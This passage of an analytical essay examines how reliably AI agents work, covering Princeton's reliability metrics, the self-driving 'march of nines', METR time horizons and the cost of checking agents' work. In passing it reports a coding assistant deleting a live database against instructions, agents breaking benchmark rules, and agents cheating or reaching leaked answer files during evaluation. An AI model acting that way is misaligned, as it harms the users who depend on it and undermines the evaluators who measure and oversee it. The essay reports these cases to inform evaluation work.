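- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% on reworded instructions scores 0.9 for rewording.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.
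- Safety depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm the violation could do. A language model judges both.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide catastrophic behavior by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### The consistency formula

If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

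(2p − 1)².

The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, 0.36 at 80% and 0 at 50%. Below 50% the score rises again, so an agent that always fails also scores 1, whereas pass^k gives credit only for success. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

The first version of the paper used a different formula, which mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five attempts scored no higher than one with a 50% success rate. Several readers noticed the error, and the final version corrects it.

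Five runs are still very few. An agent can succeed in zero to five of them, so a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04. Chance also raises the average score. If the runs are independent and the true consistency is C, the expected score after five runs is C + (1 − C)/5. A task that the agent solves exactly half the time will therefore score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and a measured score of 0.60 suggests a true value of about 0.5.

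GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Each task with mixed results across the five runs loses either 0.64 or 0.96, so GPT-5.5 had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the tasks.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores of all 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. Here are three of them:

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
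|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so the table exaggerates how much the best models improved. Even so, nearly all of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, and consistency showed no net change. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of development brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

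The clearest example is the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on GAIA. Accuracy rose from 33% to 63%, but outcome consistency only went from 0.58 to 0.60, meaning the newer model's results varied about as much from run to run.

The four agents with the highest overall reliability did better, with outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87. A score of 0.87 means that results varied on only 14% to 20% of tasks. The paper describes outcome consistency as low across all models, which seems a little harsh for these four.

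Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs differ more. Part of the pattern may also come from the formula for consistency. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency was 0.84 and GPT-5.5's was 0.60, but Haiku got only 12.9% of the answers right. The formula gives the lowest score when an agent has the same success rate on every task, and at Haiku's accuracy that score is (2 × 0.129 − 1)², or 0.55. At GPT-5.5's accuracy of 62.8%, it is 0.07. Haiku was 64% of the way from its minimum to a perfect score and GPT-5.5 was 57% of the way, so most of the difference disappears.

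### Do models know when they will fail?

Predictability improved mainly because of better calibration. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.36 on calibration and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89.

Some of this improvement comes automatically with higher accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise from 0.17 to 0.71 if its accuracy rose from Haiku's level to GPT-5.5's, even though its confidence would still not distinguish its successes from its failures.

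A harder test is whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The researchers call this discrimination and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent scored lowest. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

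Discrimination, the ability to report higher confidence when right than when wrong, would let an agent slow down at the right moment, as the driver in the replies to Vance does. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but those reports don't help its user decide which answers to check.

### Rewordings, faults and broken rules

Most agents coped well with injected faults and changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, with scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents can handle a server error but not a casually worded request. But the faults were mild. In their published pseudocode, the testing software interferes with one call in five and then retries it up to three times, so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of calls.

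Safety improved a great deal. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule on 64% of the τ-bench tasks, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, compared with a calculated rate of roughly 7% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These are everyday mistakes, and a benchmark of this size can't measure rare disasters. If an agent completed all 130 attempts (five runs of 26 tasks) without a violation, a tester could be 95% confident only that its true violation rate was below about 2.3%. Showing ten nines of reliability this way would take about 30 billion clean attempts. The limited evidence on severe failures comes from incidents, such as one in 2025 when a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

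The study also can't settle how models compare with people, because no people did the same repeated runs. It reports only that people typically get more than 90% on GAIA. The best agent got 79.2%, so it failed at least twice as often as a person typically does. The gap between Vance's drivers and Redwood's text generators is far larger, a factor of about 300,000. The two comparisons use different tasks and different definitions of failure, so no single number for the reliability gap could cover both.

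The scores also have other limits. Each benchmark was run with only one agent setup, and a different one might give different results. While checking the GAIA setup, the researchers found three ways agents could access the answers, including copies of the answer file online. They also found that every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because a software component was missing. They fixed these problems for the final version. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

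### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and 100% confidence in every answer is justified. One could therefore argue that developers should just make models more accurate, and that measuring reliability separately is redundant.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, but say that current models are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. In *New Paper*, the blog post announcing the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability remains a separate concern in unsupervised, high-stakes work until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level, but they list the possibility as one of the ways they could be wrong.

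High accuracy guarantees some aspects of reliability more than others. An agent with 99% accuracy can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96, so a sufficiently accurate agent will mostly be consistent too. It may not be robust, because it might reach 99% only with the benchmark's wording. Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. The remaining 1% could be misnamed folders or deleted databases, and the accuracy figure would be the same.

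The blog post also raises a problem for its own pessimism. If the trend in overall reliability continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years. The post rejects this forecast because it expects the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. This is Vance's rule, and much of the experience behind it comes from self-driving cars.

### Forty years of self-driving cars

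Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dated the first self-driving demonstrations to the 1980s, including a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself in 1986. Google began its project, now called Waymo, in about 2009. Around 2014, Karpathy took a Waymo ride around Palo Alto that went perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Eight years later, Vance wrote that it still wasn't in use on a large scale.

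Waymo's driverless taxi service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It gave 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone in September, although it drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The service reached this size about 40 years after the first demonstrations and about 12 years after Karpathy's perfect ride.

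A larger driverless fleet makes it possible to measure rare accidents sooner, though its size doesn't show that it is safer. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people less often than the average American driver. Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so it would need a year and a half at that pace. Minor crashes are much more common, so they allow a comparison far sooner.

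The average driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. One of Vance's commenters argued that a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who probably isn't drunk, but added that cheap robotaxis might also replace some drunk and tired drivers.

Karpathy explains the long delay as a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten years.

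Three informed sources, Karpathy, Vance, and Rabanser and colleagues, agree that each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same amount of work, but none of them measured it. Karpathy was speaking loosely and admitted that he didn't know the exact number of nines. Vance gave no data for her rule, and Rabanser and colleagues call theirs an expectation.

The rule could be wrong in either direction, depending on how engineers remove failures. Suppose a system has ten faults that each cause a failure once in a thousand runs, a hundred that each cause one once in 100,000 runs, and a thousand that each cause one once in ten million. Fixing the ten most common faults cuts the failure rate about tenfold. The next tenfold cut takes a hundred fixes, which leaves the thousand rarest faults. If engineers have to fix faults one at a time, each tenfold cut takes ten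 times as many fixes as the last, and the rule is far too optimistic. If a better model removes 90% of both common and rare faults at once, each tenfold cut takes one new model.

### What carries over to language models

Karpathy thinks the lesson applies wherever failures do great harm, including in serious software. A coding mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, so he sees almost no limit to the damage. Patel adds that a coding agent works constantly, so it would reach a given number of mistakes much sooner than a person. If a model writes a thousand times as much code as one programmer, with the same rate of serious errors per line, it will cause a thousand times as many serious errors.

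People also often stay involved after a job appears to be automated. Karpathy said that remote operators help driverless cars, so companies have partly moved the driver out of sight, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) lists remote operators among the things Waymo needs for its expansion. A company that claims to have automated a job with language models might also have staff who step in when the model gets stuck, in which case the success rate would partly reflect their work.

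The comparison with driving is weaker in other ways. Patel argued that self-driving developers spent much of the delay on basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. He compared putting a model to work in a new field to launching an existing self-driving car in a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thought language models still made too many mistakes and had too many gaps. He accepted that software spreads far more easily than anything physical. Waymo has to build and maintain a car for every extra driver, while another copy of a model needs only computing power.

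The biggest difference between driverless cars and language models is that people can often check a language model's work before using it. A car on a public road has to be safe from its first day without a driver, and nobody can review a turn before the car makes it. A person can read a draft or test a program first, so a language model can be useful while it is still quite unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between tools that assist a person and agents that act alone, and point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer checks the output. The comparison with cars fits best when an agent acts alone and its actions are hard to undo, as when it issues refunds or manages a live database.

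Driving is also a single task with a natural unit, the mile, and a fairly clear definition of failure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers normally define reliability as the chance of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A general-purpose agent has no fixed conditions, since users can ask it for almost anything, and people may disagree about whether it has failed. Waymo could also start with a few cities and add others as it became ready. A developer can similarly limit an agent to one kind of request, but the resulting reliability applies only to requests of that kind.

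Finally, even if each nine takes the same amount of work, later nines can take less time if developers increase the work they do each year. A team that does one nine's worth of work every year gains three nines in three years. If its capacity doubles each year, it gains one nine in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, for a total of seven. Progress was slow at Tesla with the people and computers it had. AI developers may be able to increase their effort much faster, especially if models do a growing share of the work.

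## How fast does success fall as tasks get longer?

If every step must be right, an agent with 99% success on each step will finish about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks. Longer tasks should therefore need more reliable models. How much more reliable depends on how quickly success falls with task length, which METR tries to measure with its time horizon.

### From human times to a horizon

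METR arrives at a time horizon in four steps:

1. METR pays experts to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.) If it has no successful times for a task, it estimates how long the task would take.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, with limits on its time and on the amount of text it processes. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
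3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
4. METR finds the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%. These are the 50% and 80% horizons.

The curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, and METR chooses h and β to make the observed results as likely as possible. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

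A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent can work unattended. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks near its horizon and always failed on others, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply even odds on every two-hour task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

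### How fast horizons have grown

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend in the 50% horizon:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Growth in time horizons seems to have sped up, but the estimates depend on which tasks are used. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days when measured from 2023 and 109 days when measured from 2024. The new tasks made the trend steeper, lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed little when the human completion times were varied, but did not vary the choice of tasks. He also couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people,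 which could change the doubling time.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve in place of a straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the flat range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o3, which was released two years later and had a horizon of about 2 hours. Part of the growth in those years probably required little improvement in ability, so the same doubling time today would mean that ability is improving faster than it was then.

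By early 2026, METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the tasks "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

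METR's November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The human completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the work-week figure is much rougher than the two hours METR once reported for GPT-5.

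Still, it is close to what the earlier trend implied. Between Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-6 Astra in September, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 25 hours at the slowest of the three rates in the table, 36 at the middle rate and 62 at the fastest. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative.

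### What moves a single model's horizon

Opus 4.6 is a useful test case because its results were near the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR first reported a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. In March 2026 it found that its software had been penalizing steep curves by mistake, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The corrected figures are 11 hours 59 minutes and about 1 hour 10 minutes.

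Other choices matter more than the mistake did. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve fits these failures poorly. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks and the model succeeds on only 90%, the fit can accommodate the failures only by becoming shallower everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

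A handful of tasks can also change the estimated horizon substantially. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

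The human times add more noise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own guesses fall within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, so the best models' 50% horizons are probably too high. One statistical correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. All of these values lie inside the original confidence interval, which was wide.

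### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of how success falls. He assumed a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of task time (again measured by how long a person would take), however far it has already got. Success then halves with every further stretch of length h:

success rate = 2^(−t/h).

By the same reasoning as for the ten-step problem, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

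The model is appealing because one number, the 50% horizon h, describes the agent completely. Success is 80% when the task length t is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times h, so the 80% horizon should always be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's curve has a second adjustable number, so this ratio can vary.

For Opus 4.6, constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon that is much too long. The first figures give a prediction of 4 hours 40 minutes, but the reported horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes. The corrected figures give 3 hours 51 minutes, still more than three times the reported horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

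The two curves differ at both ends. Here are their predictions for Opus 4.6, using the corrected figures:

| Human time | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |

If the logistic curve is right, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the model starts to complete week-long tasks now and then while it still fails one five-minute task in twenty. The long successes will impress people who see them, but not people who need the short tasks done dependably.

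Older models fit Ord's ratio better. If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. A commenter on the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculated this ratio for a dozen OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The results ranged from about 3.5 to 6.8, most of them within a factor of two of 3.1. The ratio was 10.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and is about 10 for Opus 4.6 after the correction.

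Some of the constant-hazard prediction's error comes from METR's fitting, because failures on easy tasks push the 80% horizon down and the 50% horizon up. METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which predicted held-out results better than any other method it tested. With that method, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes. Constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 41 minutes, which is too optimistic by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.3.

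A more flexible formula lets the hazard change as the task goes on:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

This is a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. When k is 1, it is the same as Ord's model, and when k is below 1, the hazard falls with length. METR also fitted this curve and found that it predicted held-out results about as well as the usual logistic curve. The horizons it gives for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5, or about 0.66 after correcting for noisy human times. With k at 0.5, making a task four times as long reduces the chance of success to that of completing two independent tasks of the original length.

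A falling hazard could mean that an agent that gets through the first hour is on the right track. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its 50% horizon is 1 hour on half of them and 100 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 43 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.15, less than half of what Ord's model predicts, even though the model holds exactly for each task. This happens because the agent fails the hard half early on and mostly succeeds on the rest.

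METR's data count against using one constant hazard for a whole set of tasks, but they don't refute the idea that the success probabilities of steps within a task multiply. Testing that idea would require tasks of one kind that vary in length, with everything else about their difficulty held fixed. METR's tasks also vary in topic and messiness.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%, so one might extrapolate the curve to 99%. The 99% horizon is h × (1/99)^(1/β) under the logistic curve and 0.0145 × h under constant hazard.

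| Claude Opus 4.6 | First reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 80% horizon | 1 h 3 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| 99% horizon, logistic curve | 9 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 99% horizon, constant hazard | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |

The estimates from the first figures differ by a factor of almost 90, and those from the corrected figures still differ by a factor of more than 30. The correction doubled the logistic estimate but changed the 50% horizon by only 17%. The Weibull curve through the same two corrected horizons gives about 7 seconds.

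The extrapolation can also fail altogether. In one of its alternative curves, METR assumes that a model fails one task in 200 for reasons unrelated to length, and it mentions research in which people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If a model failed one in 100 of the shortest tasks, its success rate would never exceed 99%, and it would have no 99% horizon.

METR declines to report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. These are good reasons, because to be 95% confident that a model succeeds on more than 99% of tasks of a given length, a tester needs about 300 varied tasks of that length and no failures. And if errors in the tests made 2% of the tasks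 impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%.

METR nevertheless expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. This seems plausible over several years but less convincing from one model to the next. On METR's first measurements, Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (289 minutes against 173) but a slightly shorter 80% horizon (about 27 minutes against 32). Rankings that change between 50% and 80% could easily change again before 99%.

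The slope also affects how much shorter tasks must be to cut the failure rate tenfold. Going from 1% to 0.1% requires tasks about a tenth as long under constant hazard, but about one-fiftieth as long with the logistic slope for Opus 4.6.

### People fail long tasks too

A fixed success rate of 50% or 80% is a strange definition of human level, because METR's testers don't reach it on long tasks. The logistic curve for their success rate falls to 50% for tasks of 98 minutes and 22% for tasks of 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a human-relative horizon, which is the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than the testers.

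GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes in these data, longer than that of METR's testers. It was more reliable than the testers on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours, but its success fell more steeply with task length, so the testers did better on longer tasks.

The human-relative horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post also found that a hyperbola fitted the growth better than an exponential. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a definite date, and an infinite horizon here means that the model is more reliable than the testers at every task length. This happens once the model's curve is higher than the testers' and no steeper, because the curves then never cross. The post projected this for September 2026.

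The projection came true early, when METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 while the author was finishing the post. The model's curve crossed the testers' at a task length of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The author warns against taking the figure seriously. The crossing point depends on the difference between two slopes, 0.40 for the model and 0.38 for the testers. If the model's slope had been 0.41 with the same 50% horizon, the curves would have crossed at a task length about a thousand times shorter. At 845,000 years, the testers' curve puts their success rate at about one in 200,000.

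A less obvious problem with the human-relative horizon is that a model can raise it by failing more short tasks, since this flattens the model's curve, as completing more long tasks does. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes, a billionth of the figure for Opus 4.5, yet its 80% horizon was longer. Opus 4.5 had the longer human-relative horizon mostly because its curve was flatter.

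METR itself cautions that it gave the testers poor incentives to finish long tasks. Testers could fail by giving up or by reaching the eight-hour time limit, so the curve partly reflects their patience and that limit. Employees whose jobs were at stake would presumably do better.

The author accepts this and recalculates with higher assumed human success rates. If people succeeded on half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall from 845,000 years to 36 minutes. The projected date for AI to surpass people at every task length would change much less, moving to the end of December 2026. If people succeeded 80% of the time, it would move to April 2027.

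Later models have closed much of the gap with people on long tasks. With METR's corrected figures, the success curve for Opus 4.6 crosses the curve for people who succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks at a task length of roughly 7.5 hours. For a model released two and a half months earlier, the curves crossed at 36 minutes. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a work week, it beats those people on 16-hour tasks. It would still be well behind people who succeed 80% of the time on 16-hour tasks, who would complete about 78% of week-long tasks. These comparisons mix different sets of tasks, and a single horizon isn't enough to test the projections, which cover tasks of every length.

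The main point holds despite the weak baseline. Requiring a model to reach 80% on month-long tasks before calling it human-level could set a standard that few people meet. But METR's data don't measure how many people could meet it, and testing better-paid people with more time would be more useful here than fitting another curve.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Every horizon so far was measured on tasks that an outsider can understand from written instructions and a program can score. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks could have a horizon of a few minutes on another kind of work.

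*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to compare 80% horizons on employees' real tasks with the horizons METR's trend implies for the same models. Faisal gives Naam's real-work horizons as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's trend implied horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

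Those multiples probably overstate the gap. Naam, an author and investor, didn't have METR measurements for the models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A safer comparison uses the 1 hour 10 minutes that METR measured for Opus 4.6, an older model, which is still four to eight times longer than the horizons on real work.

METR and the companies may not measure task length the same way, either. METR times people who are new to a project. If the companies' figures reflect how long an experienced employee would need, a 9-minute task at Google might take one of METR's testers an hour, and much of the difference would disappear.

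Naam's critics have also raised the problem of impossible tasks, which can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose nobody could do 10% of the tasks that employees give a model, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. The model then needs 89% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. With Opus 4.6's slope, that cuts an 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 22. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would be zero. It is still fair to count some of these failures, because a person in the same job would notice the missing file and ask for it.

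The gap also appears to be growing, and none of this explains why. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. A constant difference in how people time or choose tasks would lower the horizon at every date without changing its growth rate. Four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hold the measured horizon down. Still, this is the best evidence so far that progress on checkable tasks carries over only partly to ordinary work. Whether the gap is growing matters more for a forecast than its size on any one day.

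A time horizon may be the wrong measure for work that needs judgment, because it requires a clear success or failure. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work and asked whether the results met the standard it expects of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met it, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. METR's November update also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, and a philosophical argument doesn't become harder to judge in any regular way as it gets longer.

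## How much work can a model do if it succeeds only part of the time?

A model that fails most of the tasks it attempts can still be worth using, because an attempt may cost a few dollars and a person can redo the failures. Whether it saves money depends mainly on how much it costs to find the failures and how much damage the undetected ones do.

### When delegation pays

Take a task that costs h when a person does it. A company can instead let a model try, at a cost of a, and pay someone v to check the result. If the model's success rate is p, a person has to redo the task in a fraction 1 − p of cases, so the average cost is

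a + v + (1 − p)h.

This is less than h when

p × h > a + v.

Using a model saves money only if the human work it replaces is worth more, on average, than the attempt and the check together. If the task costs $100 by hand, an attempt costs $2 and a check costs $20, the model must succeed more than 22% of the time. If the check costs $80, it must succeed more than 82% of the time. The price of the attempt hardly matters here, since making it free would lower these thresholds only to 20% and 80%.

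Checking a model's work can easily take up much of the time it was meant to save. An editor who doesn't trust a translation has to read both texts closely, which may take most of the time that translating would. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* cites an Anthropic survey of 81,000 people in which the most common worry about AI was unreliability. One complaint was that having to verify the output defeats the purpose.

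The company could also run the model again after a failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, it takes 1/p attempts on average, at a total cost of (a + v)/p. With the $20 check, the break-even point is still 22%, but above that rate retrying saves more than a single attempt does. At a success rate of 50%, retrying until the model succeeds costs $44 on average, while one attempt with a person as backup costs $72. But if the model can never do the task, each retry wastes another $22.

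Knowing in advance which tasks the model can do also saves money. A model that always solves the same fifth of tasks falls just short of the 22% needed to break even, and giving it every task would cost an average of $102 per task. A company that knew which fifth to delegate would pay an average of about $84, even if it still checked the model's results.

### Errors that get past the check

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. If it misses a share m of them, and each missed failure does damage D, the average cost becomes

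a + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)h + mD].

Suppose the check misses a tenth of failures, each missed failure costs $10,000, and the other costs are $2, $20 and $100 as before. The average failure then costs $1,090. A model with a 90% success rate fails on one task in ten, which adds an average of $109 per task to the $22 for the attempt and the check. Delegating a task to the model therefore costs $131 on average, $31 more than the $100 it costs without the model.

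Here are the success rates at which delegation breaks even when a missed failure costs $10,000:

| Share of failures missed | $20 check | $80 check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 98% |

A better check can therefore be worth more than a better model. With a model that is right 70% of the time, delegation loses a lot of money if a $20 check misses one failure in ten, but is profitable if the check misses only one in a hundred. Dropping the check would save $20 per task but raise the required success rate to 99%.

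These figures underestimate the cost of the human worker, who presumably makes a $10,000 mistake now and then. If people leave such a mistake in more than about one task in 300, the model with 90% success is cheaper after all.

In software, a quick check can miss a model's failures. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports results from SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 programming tasks based on real security flaws. The best system, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that worked on 72.6% of the tasks but was secure on only 29%. So at least 60% of its working solutions were insecure, and a user who tested only whether the program worked would have accepted all of these insecure solutions.

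### Why a low success rate is enough in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can do nearly all of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its software checks each step against the statement to be proved. The computing is also cheap. *Eureka* (2026), which describes an open-source service for finding Lean proofs, reports a cost of $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts, on a set of university competition problems.

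If checking costs almost nothing and misses almost nothing, a wrong answer wastes only the computing, and the average cost of a success is a/p. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A prerelease version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. Its 3% success rate works out to about $10,000 per solved problem, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be modest for an important result.

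Human checking would make each solution much more expensive. If an expert had to spend $2,000 worth of time on each of the 68 results, each solution would cost about $78,000. Models have also produced many bad proofs for experts to read. *LeanMarathon* (2026) mentions an earlier Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct".

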